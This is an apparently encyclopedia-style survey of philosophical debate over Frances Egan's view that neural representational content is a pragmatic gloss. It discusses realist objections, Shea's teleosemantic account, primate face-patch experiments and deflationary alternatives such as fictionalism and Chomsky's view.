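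This works only if edgedows are edges on Earth and shadows on Twin Earth. If "edgedow" meant "edge or shadow", Visua would miss many edgedows on Earth, since it doesn't respond to shadows there, and the correlations would favor "edge". Egan allows for this by saying that the textbook needs auxiliary assumptions about how edgedows relate to edges on one planet and to shadows on the other. But a realist can then object that "edgedow" is an artificial category, and that a good theory of content would exclude it for that reason, not because a textbook that used it would sell badly.

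### What limits the choice of content

The theorist could not have written that Visua represents the price of gold. Egan illustrates this constraint with the Dow Jones index. Interpreting a system's states as representing stock prices is justified only if the states track the market, which, barring a miracle, requires that market prices affect them. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, written for a January 2026 online symposium on her book, Egan calls such correlations "objective determinants of content" and says that describing them is an essential part of the theory.

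The system also has to use the state in a way that serves the ability, so a correlation is not enough. Suppose a patch of visual cortex warms up whenever its owner has a fever. If no process in the visual system responds to the temperature, a theorist of vision has no reason to say that the temperature represents fever.

The ability under study narrows the choice further. Theorists of vision look for properties that can affect the pattern of light reaching the eye, such as changes in depth, while theorists of motor control look for object positions and joint angles.

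Several candidate contents usually fit a structure's causes and use. The structure that Marr calls EDGE can result from several kinds of physical change in the scene. A theorist who finds the full list too unwieldy may say instead that zero-crossings represent discontinuities in the image, which is a fact about the retina and not the scene. According to Egan, the theorist chooses the description that readers will find easier to follow at that point in the explanation. Similarly, a theorist may describe what the frog represents as a "fly" when explaining the animal's place in its environment and as a "small dark moving thing" when explaining how its eyes work.

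How much this proves depends on which of these factors reflect explanatory interests. How a structure is used is as much a causal matter as what it correlates with, and Egan herself includes the processes that operate on a structure in the theory proper. Defenders of a naturalistic relation can therefore include use in that relation. Egan's view is supported only by the choice among the candidate contents that remain after all the causal facts are taken into account. She argues inductively, from the failure of naturalistic theories so far, that this choice always depends on interests. In *Content is pragmatic*, she adds a recent example, arguing that Nicholas Shea's theory of content, which he presents as naturalistic, arrives at determinate contents only with the help of pragmatic considerations.

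### What the gloss is for

People want to know how they see where things are or how they pick up a cup, and a theory stated in terms of vectors and Gaussians may not seem to be about either. The gloss mainly serves to connect the mathematics to the ability, and Egan calls cognitive content the "connective tissue" between them. For example, Shadmehr and Wise's model begins with a function that maps joint angles and muscle sensations to the position of the hand. Egan informally describes this step as coordinating the way the hand looks to a person with the way it feels. Readers can recognize that ability from their own experience, and can then see what the function contributes to it.

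In choosing a gloss, the theorist also selects one link in a causal chain. When a person sees a cat walk across a yard, light reflects off the cat, a catlike pattern forms on the person's retina, and a series of neural events ends with the person calling the cat. A state late in the series carries information about all the earlier stages. If the theorist wants to explain how people deal with cats, she will say that the state represents the cat, because the cat is what the person has to deal with. If she glossed it as representing the retinal pattern, she would draw attention to the optics of the eye.

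Egan uses this view to explain why content seems causally important. She thinks philosophers have "the cart before the horse" when they say, as they often do, that a state plays its role in the brain because of what it represents. On her view, the state already has its causes and effects, and theorists choose a content that draws attention to the ones that matter to them, which is why the content fits the causal role so well.

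The gloss also helps people follow a long process. Marr could have given the output of his edge filter an arbitrary name, such as Egan's "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17". A student who met thirty such names between the retina and the finished percept would soon lose track of the process. With the name EDGE, the student can tell how far the process has got. Earlier structures represent the intensity of light and changes in intensity, and later ones represent depth and the orientation of surfaces. Egan uses capitals to refer to the structure itself, whatever content anyone assigns to it. A gloss of this sort may idealize considerably, since it is meant to keep the reader oriented.

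A content can also serve as a placeholder for a mechanism that nobody has found yet. Vision scientists can speak of "shape from shading", the ability to recover a surface's shape from its pattern of light and dark, before they have a theory of how the brain does it. A researcher may suppose that some cells in the primary visual cortex represent edges, then look for the structures involved and measure what they respond to. Once she has an exact account, she may revise her original description. Egan concedes that "gloss" is not quite the right word early in such research, when there is little or no theory to gloss.

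In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, the philosophers Mace and Roskies base an objection on this last role. An experimenter looking for vehicles among the brain's many signals has to decide whether to examine the rate of spikes or their timing, and whether to examine single cells, populations or circuits. According to Mace and Roskies, experimenters decide by finding a signal that correlates with something in the experiment, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally taking the signal to represent it. They then revise their views of the vehicle, its content and the function together. Mace and Roskies argue that if content is so central to identifying vehicles, it is "disingenuous" to put content outside the theory while treating the vehicles as real.

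Egan replies that the onset of the cue is an event with which neural activity correlates, not a content, and that the correlation belongs to the theory. She adds that a content can help a researcher discover a vehicle without being essential to it. This answers the point about discovery, because how people find a thing does not determine what kind of thing it is. But Mace and Roskies also think that the facts often leave open which groupings of neural activity count as vehicles. If two groupings fitted all the correlations equally well, and researchers could choose between them only by appealing to content, content would do more than help researchers find vehicles. Egan would have to show that researchers can always choose between such groupings by their causes and effects, or accept that her realism about vehicles is less secure than it looks.

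### Indispensable to people who explain

Egan thinks cognitive science should keep the gloss, and she criticizes Noam Chomsky for treating talk of content as having no legitimate function. She also holds that the theory proper is sufficient without the gloss. She reconciles these views by distinguishing what explains an ability from what people need in order to see that it has been explained.

Egan draws a comparison with biology, where biochemists explain life in terms of carbon-based molecules, without mentioning the vital force that people once thought distinguished living things. A student who wants to know what makes a plant alive may feel that the subject has changed. A good teacher then points out which reactions amount to feeding, growing and reproducing. The student may need this help to understand the explanation, but it adds nothing to the biochemistry.

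Egan thinks that even a successful naturalistic theory of content would need a gloss. The conditions for a state to mean "cat" would probably be long and complicated, and a reader might check that a state met them all without understanding why that amounted to meaning anything. Mindless things might also meet such conditions. Some philosophers argue that plants' internal daily clocks represent time, though nobody supposes that plants have thoughts. A gloss would still have to connect the conditions with the thoughts and feelings people know from their own experience.

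This also answers Mace and Roskies, who think Egan invented the gloss to avoid the problem of naturalizing content. Egan argues that scientific theories in general come with such glosses. Scientists want their theories to hold everywhere, including places where the terms that make them easy to understand in familiar settings would not apply.

### Abilities described in intentional terms

The comparison with life leads to a harder objection. Vision scientists want to explain how people see what is where, and describing the ability this way already assumes that people represent their surroundings. Wolfgang, who questioned Egan on the Brains Blog, concluded that purposes affect the whole theory, so nobody can separate the theory proper from a pragmatic gloss.

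Egan is right that an explanation of something intentional need not itself be intentional, as the kidney stone example showed. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan rejects the "widespread (though not universal) presumption" that theories of cognitive abilities must characterize them in ineliminably intentional terms.

But an explanation must account for everything it sets out to explain, and the abilities on Egan's list differ in this respect. We can describe reaching without intentional terms by saying that the hand arrives at the cup from many starting postures without knocking it over. The theory proper explains all of that. Egan also lists "knowing the location of an object in view" among the abilities that the computational sciences aim to explain. A person who knows where the cup is must be right about its location, but Egan holds that the states in the theory have accuracy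 conditions only relative to a gloss.

In *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, the philosopher Chirimuuta quotes a passage from Egan's book that confirms this. Egan writes that the causal account alone explains how a subject's activity is directed at things in the world, but "doesn't yield determinate content and correctness conditions". Those come only when somebody adds an appropriate gloss. So the theory proper explains why a person's inner states and movements reliably fit the position of the cup. Egan has to maintain that the only thing then left to explain about knowing where the cup is is why people find it useful to describe the fit as knowledge. Biologists succeeded with a claim of this kind about life. Egan and her realist critics disagree mainly about whether such a claim is also true of knowledge.

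Chirimuuta thinks science could not settle the matter. She draws on Wilfrid Sellars, who contrasted the scientific picture of the world with the everyday picture, in which people have reasons and mean things by what they say. She argues that if scientific explanations may refer only to causes, they leave out meaning because of that rule, not because science has discovered something about meaning. Egan replies that nobody has to choose between the two pictures, because everyday psychology covers causes as well as reasons. People attribute beliefs, she says, both to predict what others will do and to judge whether they are being rational. Chirimuuta's point does not refute Egan's argument about computational theories, but it limits what follows from it. If a theory of vision can do without cognitive content, that alone is no reason to doubt that a person's belief about a cup is really about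 the cup.

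## The realist case that content does explanatory work

Content realists hold that a theory of vision needs cognitive content. In their view, states of the visual system have contents regardless of what anyone wants to explain, and these contents help to explain what the animal does. In *Defending Representation Realism*, Ramsey (2021) argues that deflationary views misdescribe scientific practice, turn out to be realist, or end up denying that there are representations.

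### Tolerating some indeterminacy

Egan's doubts about naturalistic content rest largely on cases like the frog's. Orlandi agrees with Ramsey that these cases are unpersuasive. If we cannot say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Some attributions of content are better than others, depending on how the mechanism works, which system it belongs to and where the animal lives.

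This reply would be decisive if the problem were only ignorance, because a state can have a content that nobody is able to identify. But Egan claims that several candidate contents would remain even if we knew all the causal facts. Ramsey, quoted in Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), responds that some indeterminacy "is to be expected and should be tolerated". A mountain exists independently of surveyors, even though no fact settles exactly where it ends and they may draw the line where it suits them.

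The comparison works for part of the frog's case. Suppose an experimenter triggers the frog's cells with an electrode in an empty tank. The state is then inaccurate whether it represents a fly, food or a small dark moving thing, so a realist can count this as an error without choosing among them. But when a metal pellet triggers the cells, the state is accurate if it represents a small dark moving thing and inaccurate if it represents a fly or food. The realist must then either accept that there is no fact about whether the frog has made a mistake, or find further facts that settle the question.

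Ramsey and Orlandi also argue that a state can have a real meaning even if it could have meant something else. The word "gift" means poison in German, but it still means a present in English. They are right, but English speakers' habits fix the meaning of "gift", and a realist has to say what fixes meaning in a brain. Orlandi suggests that realism would explain why a mathematical description predicts a system's behavior so well, since the system would really be computing with vehicles that have content. That explanation seems unnecessary, because the description predicts the behavior by matching the way the vehicles cause one another, as it would in a brain in a vat.

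### Shea's account

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea tries to narrow the candidates using only causal facts. He begins with what a system achieves. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances. The system must also produce it because natural selection favored it, the animal learned it from feedback, it helps keep the organism alive, or a designer intended it.

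The system performs its task functions by exploiting relations between its internal states and the world. Two such relations are correlation and structural correspondence, which is the relation between a map and a town. A rat's place cells are neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighboring places tend to fire together. If the rat uses this pattern to work out routes, then on Shea's account two cells firing together represents their places being close together.

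A state correlates with many things, and Shea chooses among them by asking which correlation plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The state represents the condition in that correlation. Suppose a rat at location L in a maze sees food, computes a route and sets off. It has found food this way from L before, and that success reinforced the whole routine. The place cell that fires during the routine correlates with being at L, but also with being near a black dot on the floor and with seeing certain landmarks at certain angles. The rat's direction led to food because the rat was at L. The dot can help explain why the rat learned the routine only as a sign of L, so the cell represents L.

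Egan objects that the word "unmediated" hides a pragmatic choice. Flies cause the frog's cells to fire, and so do small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. All three causal claims are objectively true, and she sees no sense in which one cause is more direct than the others. An explanation that mentions food is merely easier to follow once somebody has described the frog's task as getting food. In her view, Shea lets a preference for transparent explanations select the content.

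Shea answers that his rule concerns what caused the frog's ancestors to survive, not what causes the cells to fire. A fly at the right spot kept a frog alive, but the fly's being black did not. Similarly, he says, mass tips a pair of scales, even though the volume of everyday objects may correlate with their mass. This is a good answer because the causes of survival don't depend on what anybody wishes to explain. Frogs that swallowed pale flies would have lived, and frogs that swallowed black pellets would have starved. Shea allows that it may be unclear whether the cause of survival was the fly as a biological kind or the fly as flying food, so a little indeterminacy remains.

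Shea's account also has to cover the intermediate states of a computation, which may have no direct connection with success. In one of his cases, an animal learns to reach for a moving object. Some of its brain states correlate with the color of surfaces and others with motion at single points, and the brain combines them into a state that correlates with the whole object's direction of motion. Only that direction matters to the success of the reach. Shea assigns contents to the earlier states by a further causal test. The conditions they represent must together make that direction of motion more likely, and must do so in a way that parallels how the states produce the final one.

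Shea's rule is thus objective, but so are some of its rivals. The philosopher Karen Neander assigns content according to what cells respond to. In the toad, certain cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, fire when something wormlike moves in front of the animal, but not in response to food that doesn't look like this. Neander concludes that they represent a moving wormlike stimulus, whereas Shea would say they represent food. They could agree about everything that makes the cells fire and everything that keeps toads alive, and still assign different contents. Egan can therefore still object that interests decide which rule to apply. Shea needs a reason to think that his rule captures representation itself, and the one he gives is that the facts it picks out belong together in nature and explain why behavior succeeds or fails.

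Egan thinks those facts are enough for the explanation, without any mention of content. Shea points out that very different stimuli can come from the same state of the world, and that different movements can bring about the same result. An explanation that listed only stimuli and movements would miss what the different stimuli have in common, and what the different movements have in common. Egan agrees that the explanation must mention the distant state of the world, but she says it is enough to state that an internal structure correlates with it. On her view, calling the structure a representation of that state is a convenience. Shea had anticipated this in his book and replied that anyone who accepts all these facts is only disputing a label, but Egan denies that the disagreement is verbal.

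In his later reply, Shea says that he relies on more than correlations. Correlations can explain how an animal reliably brings about an outcome, but he needs the history of selection or learning to explain why that outcome counts as a success. Egan could add this history to the theory proper, since it is also causal. But if Shea is right about what content is, a theory that includes all these facts already includes the content, just as a chemist who describes H₂O has described water without using the word. So the charge that content is idle depends on the charge that interests select it, since content fixed by causal facts alone would not be idle.

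### Taking something to be a sphere

Mohan Matthen argues that content is needed to explain how people respond to what they see. In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen starts with a retinal cell that responds in opposite ways to light at the center of its small patch of the visual field and light in the ring around it. Suppose the center adds 4 to the cell's firing rate in light and subtracts 4 in darkness, while each quarter of the ring subtracts 1 in light and adds 1 in darkness. In uniform light or uniform darkness, the effects cancel. They don't cancel when an edge crosses the patch with darkness on its left and light on its right. When only the left quarter of the ring is dark, the total is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. When the edge has passed the center and only the right quarter is still lit, the total is −4 + 3 − 1 = −2. The cell fires above its resting rate when the edge is just left of center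 and below it when the edge is just right of center.

Matthen accepts that this is a mathematical function, and that describing how excitation and inhibition add up explains how the cell computes it. He thinks no such description can supply cognitive content, because it cannot account for error. A cleverly lit surface can look exactly like a sphere. The visual system computes the same function for the surface as for a real sphere, so the function alone cannot explain why seeing the surface as a sphere is a mistake.

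Matthen proposes that people's responses make the difference. When people see something that looks like a sphere, they cup their hands to pick it up, and they expect it to roll if it is on a slope. They have learned that spheres roll, not that things with a certain pattern of shading roll, and they can tell the two apart by touch. So, he argues, they expect this thing to roll because they have taken it to be a sphere. If children everywhere came to respond this way with little exposure to spheres, he would conclude that the link is innate. The content "sphere" would then be a fact about the visual system rather than an interpretation added from outside.

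Egan's reply to Matthen answers a companion paper of his, *No Explanation without Representation* (2013), and doesn't discuss the retinal cell, but her central point applies there too. She thinks Matthen assumes that conscious experience can have content only if the unconscious states that produce it also have content. A person may take something to be a sphere, but a theory of how this happens need not attribute the content "sphere" to the states it describes. She also rejects the suggestion that we need content to explain why people have the motor control system they do, since biologists can explain why some animals have compound eyes without appealing to content.

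Matthen's example of the slope is harder to dismiss than that comparison suggests, because it concerns how seeing, touching and expecting fit together. But it too has a causal explanation. The shading and the feel of a ball could both activate the same internal state, and experience could have connected that state with rolling. This explains the expectation but not why it is mistaken when the appearance is a trick of the light, so Matthen can still say that Egan's theory omits something.

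### The face patches

Some realists argue from a whole family of theories, as Michael Rescorla does from Bayesian models of perception. Heemskerk argues from a single experiment, a well-known study of face recognition. He accepts Egan's two conditions for content to belong in the theory proper: scientists must sort states partly by their content, and a naturalistic relation must fix that content. He claims that the study meets both.

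*The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) reports recordings from 205 neurons in the face patches of two macaques. Face patches are small regions of the temporal lobe that respond much more to faces than to other things. Of these neurons, 106 were in the middle patches, ML and MF, and 99 were in AM, a patch further forward.

The researchers needed a way to describe any face with a short list of numbers. They took photographs of 200 people and marked 58 landmarks on each, such as points along the outline of the face. The positions of the landmarks gave the *shape* of the face. They then warped every photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions. They called the remaining differences between the pictures, such as skin color and texture, *appearance*. They used principal components analysis, a statistical method, to find the 25 dimensions along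 which shape varied most and the 25 along which appearance varied most. The first dimension of shape, for instance, combines the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They could then describe any face as a list of 50 numbers, $\mathbf{f}$.

Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 artificial faces from this space and showed each one to the monkeys for 150 milliseconds, three to five times per cell. They found that a cell's firing rate, $r$, is roughly a weighted sum of the 50 numbers:

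$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c_0$$

The weights $\mathbf{c}$ define the cell's preferred axis, which is a direction in the space of faces, and $c_0$ is a constant. On average, a cell responded significantly to about six of the 50 dimensions. Most cells in the middle patches gave more weight to shape, and most cells in AM gave more weight to appearance.

Under this formula, very different faces should produce the same response in a cell if they differ only at right angles to its axis. In two dimensions, for example, a cell with weights (0.8, 0.6) gives 2 for both the face (1, 2) and the face (2.5, 0). The researchers computed the axes of some AM cells while recording from them, and made such faces for each one. The cells' responses varied only 8.5 percent as much along these other directions as along the axis. This is strong evidence against the idea that each cell stands for a particular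 person.

If firing rates are weighted sums of features, one can also work backward from rates to features. Chang and Tsao fitted a linear decoder to the responses to 1,999 of 2,000 faces and used it to reconstruct the remaining one. With all the cells, the decoder picked out the right face from 40 about 75 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent by guessing. They also showed people a reconstruction beside the original face and one other. People chose the original in 88.3 percent of trials when the other face was random, and in 69.6 percent when it was the most similar of 39.

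### Heemskerk's two conditions

Heemskerk points out that cells in both regions compute the same function, the dot product in the formula for $r$. Chang and Tsao nevertheless treat them as two types of cell because one type deals with shape and the other with appearance. They say themselves that the regions differ in the axes they encode and not in the coding scheme. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao sort the cells by content.

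The obvious objection is that dot products with different weights are different functions, as 3*x* and 5*x* are. Given the face (1, 2), a cell that weighs only the first number outputs 1, and a cell that weighs only the second outputs 2. On Egan's definition of computing, these cells compute different functions because they pair the same arguments with different values. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and replies that no mathematical principle determines the weights, and that we would learn very little from the numbers about recognizing faces without knowing which features they measure. That is true, but Egan's ecological component is meant to specify what the numbers measure.

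The formula also favors Heemskerk because its 50 numbers describe pictures on a screen, not signals arriving at the cell. Chang and Tsao suppose that a hierarchy of earlier areas extracts the features, and their formula summarizes everything between the screen and the recorded neuron. The formula therefore already relates the brain to something outside it, so a defender of Egan cannot treat it as the function the cell computes from its own inputs and add the outside world later.

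Heemskerk also has to show that a change of content would change the system itself, since he reads Egan as requiring this. He imagines that all faces become flat like a mannequin's but each emits its own sound, and that the cells in the middle patches come to respond to the sounds. Either the monkey can no longer recognize faces, or it recognizes them by a different method. Heemskerk counts both as changes to the system. But here the brain has new inputs, whereas Visua and Twin Visua are physical duplicates whose surroundings differ. If only the surroundings change, the monkey may fail to recognize faces while every part of its brain works as before, just as a key may fail to open a door because somebody has replaced the lock. Heemskerk meets Egan's first condition only if such a failure counts as a change to the system, and Egan has no reason to grant that.

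His argument that the content is naturalistic is more promising. Neuroscientists such as Lee de-Wit have warned that researchers can often extract more from brain activity than the brain can. Heemskerk turns this warning into a rule that a state represents only what earlier areas can detect and later areas can decode. He illustrates it with "grue", a philosopher's term for the property of being either green and seen before 2040 or blue and seen later. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. A researcher with a clock could use it to detect grue. But if the neurons that receive its signals treat every rate above 50 as 50, the brain can't, so the neuron doesn't represent grue. The rule also implies that face cells don't represent hands. Hands are usually present when faces are, but the cells don't process anything about them.

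These limits come from the brain rather than from anyone's interests, but they leave less content than people might want. Heemskerk says that face cells represent shape only in the study's technical sense, and he agrees with Egan that the most natural description of them, as representing *faces*, is a gloss.

The limits also don't solve the frog's problem. A face and a photograph of it can send the same signals through the same areas, so neither detection nor decoding determines whether the cells represent the shape of a head or the shape of an image. Heemskerk regards any remaining indeterminacy as harmless if the candidate descriptions pick out the same thing, but a head and a picture are different things. He suggests that toads may be able to decode only little black dots, which would give their cells roughly the content that Shea's rule excludes. So two realists, each with an objective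 rule, reach different conclusions about a very simple state, as Egan would expect.

### Whether the brain uses what researchers decode

By Heemskerk's own standard, the decoding results don't yet establish that the face cells have the content he assigns to them. Chang and Tsao did the decoding themselves, using responses they had recorded from the cells one after another and combined later, whereas a brain would have to use cells that are active together. The monkeys only had to look at a spot on the screen to get juice, so the experiment didn't connect the cells' responses with recognizing anybody. Accurate reconstruction shows that the cells covary with features of the pictures in a simple, linear way, a fact that Egan's theory proper can include without mentioning content. Heemskerk acknowledges that whether the brain itself decodes the same features needs further testing. He also cites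 Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues, who found that only some of the information they could decode from brain activity was related to behavior.

In *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) dispute the claim that the study they discuss cracked the code for recognizing individual faces. They note that researchers had long proposed that populations of cells encode identity, and call the rival idea of one cell per face a straw man.

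Later recordings show that the code is less stable than the formula suggests. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* points out that researchers had tested the formula only with unfamiliar faces. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from ML and AM in three macaques while showing the animals more than a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects. They calculated each cell's axis in 20-millisecond windows instead of averaging over the whole response. At first, a cell's axis was about the same for faces as for other objects and pointed toward faces, which is useful for detecting a face. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the axis changed across the population within 20 milliseconds. In 62 percent of ML cells and 57 percent of AM cells, it clearly reversed along the two main dimensions.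 The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces, and none of these changes happened with other objects.

When Shi and colleagues trained a decoder on the early responses and applied it to the late ones, or vice versa, it could not reconstruct the faces at all. Chang and Tsao had counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds, a period that includes the switch. Anyone who defines content by what later areas can decode must now find out whether those areas decode early and late spikes differently. If they do, a realist can say that the same cells first represent that a face is present and then represent which face it is. Egan can say, with equal support from the recordings, that the weights $\mathbf{c}$ change and that the new weights distinguish faces better.

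An experiment that intervened on the cells would be more informative. Shi and colleagues mention earlier work in which stimulating face patches distorted how faces looked but not how other objects looked, so activity there affects perception. Suppose researchers could also turn the pattern for one face into the pattern for another, and a monkey trained to report whom it saw then chose the second face. This would be good evidence that the rest of the brain uses the features in the way Heemskerk's rule requires. But Egan could accept the result too, since it would show that a pattern that normally correlates with the second face causes the monkey to choose it. The two would still disagree about whether, while the first face was on the screen, the pattern was inaccurate independently of anyone's interests.

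## Other ways of deflating mental representation

Several philosophers share Egan's doubts about content realism but disagree with her and with one another about whether the vehicles are real, whether content is real in some weaker sense, and whether scientists could stop talking about content. Egan holds that the vehicles are real, that a state has a determinate content only relative to a gloss, and that people will always need the gloss even though it is not part of the theory proper.

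### Chomsky's representations of nothing

Linguists explain why the phrase "old men and women" has two meanings by assigning it two structures. In one, "old" goes with "men" only, and in the other it goes with "men and women". Linguists call these structures representations, but Noam Chomsky thinks it is a mistake to ask what they represent. He uses "representation" to name a structure in the mind, and linguistic theory explains what speakers can do by describing how the mind builds and uses such structures. He takes the same view of vision. When people in an experiment see flashes on a screen as a rotating cube, he thinks there is no point in asking whether their internal states represent a cube or the flashes, because the theory of how they come to see a cube contains no notion of content.

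Slezak (2007) argues that the philosopher Michael Devitt wrongly ascribes an intentional notion of representation to Chomsky. The linguist David Adger takes a similar view in *What are linguistic representations?* (2022). He argues that linguistic representations are simply structures abstracted from brain states, and explains how other systems can use them without their being about anything. On the opposing view, linguistic representations are about phonemes, clauses and noun phrases. Georges Rey argues that these don't exist, which would make them representations of things that don't exist, like pictures of unicorns.

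In a passage of her book that Chirimuuta quotes, Egan writes that Chomsky is in a sense right, because "representation" and "content" will eventually drop out of a naturalistic explanation of our abilities. But she keeps the intentional gloss, because people still need to see that the theory has answered their questions. She compares the unexplained intentional notions to a debt, and says that "the theory needs the intentional gloss to show that the debt has been settled."

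This is a better reason for some abilities than for others. If a theory of reaching never mentioned a cup, most readers would wonder what it had to do with reaching. But a theory of syntax explains, among other things, why speakers accept some strings of words and reject others, and readers can see this without being told what a noun phrase represents. Chomsky's indifference to content is therefore easier to defend for syntax than for vision.

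### Dennett's stance and fictionalism

In the 1970s and 1980s, Daniel Dennett had already developed a deflationary view of belief that doesn't depend on inner vehicles. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves without knowing its program. She assumes that it wants to win and knows the position, works out which move it ought to make, and expects that move. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. In his view, anything whose behavior people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, in the only sense in which anything has them. He argues that the stance picks out real patterns. A person can order shares by phone, by email or by nodding to a broker, and someone who predicted only her bodily movements would miss what these have in common.

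Egan denies that her view is a version of Dennett's. The structures that a gloss interprets have their causes and effects whether or not anyone interprets them. Two chess computers that always made the same moves would pass Dennett's test equally well, but Egan would have to look inside them to find out whether they used the same vehicles.

Fictionalists give up more than Egan does. They treat "this cell represents an edge" like "Sherlock Holmes lives on Baker Street", which is correct within a story but not literally true. Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, explains that this view is attractive because it promises to spare philosophers from having to find a naturalistic basis for content, while letting scientists keep a useful way of talking.

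Sprevak then raises two serious objections. The first is that fictionalism does not avoid the problem of finding a naturalistic basis for representation. This is plausible, because some versions of the story are better than others. Conan Doyle could settle where Holmes lives by writing it down, but nobody can settle by decree that a cell in the visual cortex represents edges and not the price of gold. A fictionalist who says which facts about the cell make the first description better has already done much of what a naturalistic theory tries to do. The second objection is that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science needs them to explain. Egan rejects fictionalism for a similar reason, since fictional objects cannot play causal roles in the brain. On her view the representational vehicles are real, so they can play those roles. This doesn't make content explanatory,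 but she never claimed that it was.

Some fictionalists extend their view to the whole mind. In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon defends the view that the mind as an inner world of representations is merely a useful fiction. Critics call the main difficulty "cognitive collapse": make-believe is itself a mental state, so the fictionalist seems to need real minds to do the pretending. Toon argues that fictionalists can avoid this problem. Sprevak's topic is narrower, since a fictionalist about neural representations can still say that scientists really do think and pretend.

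### Simplification and idealization

Chirimuuta (2024), in *Evaluating Neural Representations*, asks what neuroscientists gain by talking about representations, and leaves open whether there are any. The paper starts from the fact that a single event in the brain has many causes. A cell in the visual cortex fires because other neurons excited it, ion channels opened, the retina converted light into a signal, and there was an edge in front of the animal. Cognitive neuroscientists want to know how brain activity fits an animal's behavior to its surroundings, so they care most about the edge. Saying that the cell represents the edge justifies leaving out the steps in between, because one thing can represent another whatever the causal chain between them. A portrait, for example, can represent a face that never existed.

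She compares this with the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. A warbler starts migrating on a certain day because its hormones have changed, but also because there is food where it is going. The second explanation leaves out the anatomy and physiology through which natural selection produced the behavior. Biologists accept this omission because they assume that a species must fit its environment to survive. Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists similarly assume that brain activity is usefully related to distant things, and that the word "represents" conveys those relations.

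Coelho Mollo, in *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, doubts that simplification is the main point. Cognitive scientists want to explain how an animal's behavior depends on things around it, and describing only the intermediate steps would explain something else. He adds that if representations appear in many successful explanations, neutrality about them is hard to justify. Chirimuuta replies that the simplification serves exactly the purpose of explaining how behavior depends on the surroundings. She stays neutral because, in practice, accepting neural representations commits people to naturalizing them, which suggests that psychological terms need justification from a supposedly more basic science. If she had to choose a position, she would prefer to treat representational relations as basic. Coelho Mollo answers that current theories of content use ideas from cognitive science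 itself, such as learning, and that scientists may want to know how representation relates to other things even if it doesn't have to be justified in terms of them.

In *Deflationary Realism*, Coelho Mollo (2020) accepts representations as real but idealized. A traveler's map helps explain how she reaches a town she can't see, and scientists want a similar explanation of how a rat reaches food that is out of sight. He argues that this shared aim justifies extending the model of public representation to the brain, even though the fit is only partial, since the brain lacks the legend and reader that a map has. He thinks worries about determinate content come from pressing the comparison too far. Engineers likewise model water as a continuous fluid and accept that the model gives a velocity to points between the molecules.

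Like Ramsey's tolerance of indeterminacy, this view implies that there may be no precise answer to whether the frog's state represents a fly or food.

Kirchhoff draws the opposite conclusion from idealization. He denies that idealized models can be literally true of a brain, and in his *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* he argues that Egan must give up realism about vehicles as well as about content. But an idealized description can describe something real. Physicists can model a gas as if its molecules had no size, even though the molecules exist. This helps Egan defend realism about vehicles, whose causes and effects researchers can investigate apart from any one model. It doesn't show that Coelho Mollo is right to think content is also something real under an idealized description, because content might belong only to the description, like the lines of latitude on a globe.

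For Rosa Cao, representations depend on what researchers can do with them. Drayson (2025) reports in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* that, on Cao's view, a neural state can serve as a representation to the extent that changes researchers make to it match changes in the content that the animal's behavior reflects. What representations there are then depends on researchers' probes as well as their interests, so a finer electrode might reveal representations that a coarser one could not. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan's own view may turn into one like Cao's or Chirimuuta's.

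| View | Are the vehicles real? | Is content real? | Could scientists stop talking about content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content realism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chomsky | Yes, as structures | No | Yes |
| Egan | Yes | Only relative to a gloss | In the theory, but not in the gloss |
| Fictionalism, as Sprevak describes it | As neural states, but not as representations | Only within the fiction | Only at a high cost |
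| Coelho Mollo's deflationary realism | Yes, though idealized | Yes, though idealized | No |
| Cao | Relative to probes and interests | Relative to probes and interests | Only if it stopped being useful |
| Chirimuuta | Left open | Left open | Not conveniently |
| Dennett, on beliefs | Not required | Yes, as a pattern in behavior | Not without losing predictions |

### Ramsey's dilemma

Ramsey objects that deflationary views like these either are untrue to scientific practice or turn into realism or eliminativism, the view that science should do without representations. In *Content Pragmatism Defended*, Coelho Mollo (2017) replied to an earlier version of this objection, and to Karen Neander and William Bechtel. Content pragmatism covers views like Egan's, on which content depends partly on explanatory purposes. Coelho Mollo aimed only to show that it is coherent, and he has since said he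 doubts that it is true.

Bechtel argues from scientific practice. After discovering place cells in the 1970s, researchers found other cells that respond to the direction of a rat's head or to boundaries. Bechtel thinks it would be hard to understand why they did this work if they weren't trying to find out what the cells represent. Coelho Mollo replies that researchers may use "represent" for little more than a reliable causal link, as Ramsey himself had argued in 2007. Egan says the real achievement was discovering what each cell responds to and how it affects the rat's behavior.

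The history is compatible with both accounts, so it doesn't refute Egan. But it shows that she relies on practice selectively. She follows Marr when he treats the mathematical description as the essential one, but reinterprets neuroscientists when they say they aim to find out what a cell represents. To justify this, she has to argue that the mathematics supports predictions that talk of content does not.

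Philosophers disagree about whether experiments could settle the matter directly. Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that neuroscientists already observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, and Bence Nanay makes a similar argument from manipulation. Drayson disagrees. Brain scans show changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity by comparing tasks and averaging over many scans. An electrode records a cell's firing more directly, but calling that firing a representation relies on a theory of what representations are.

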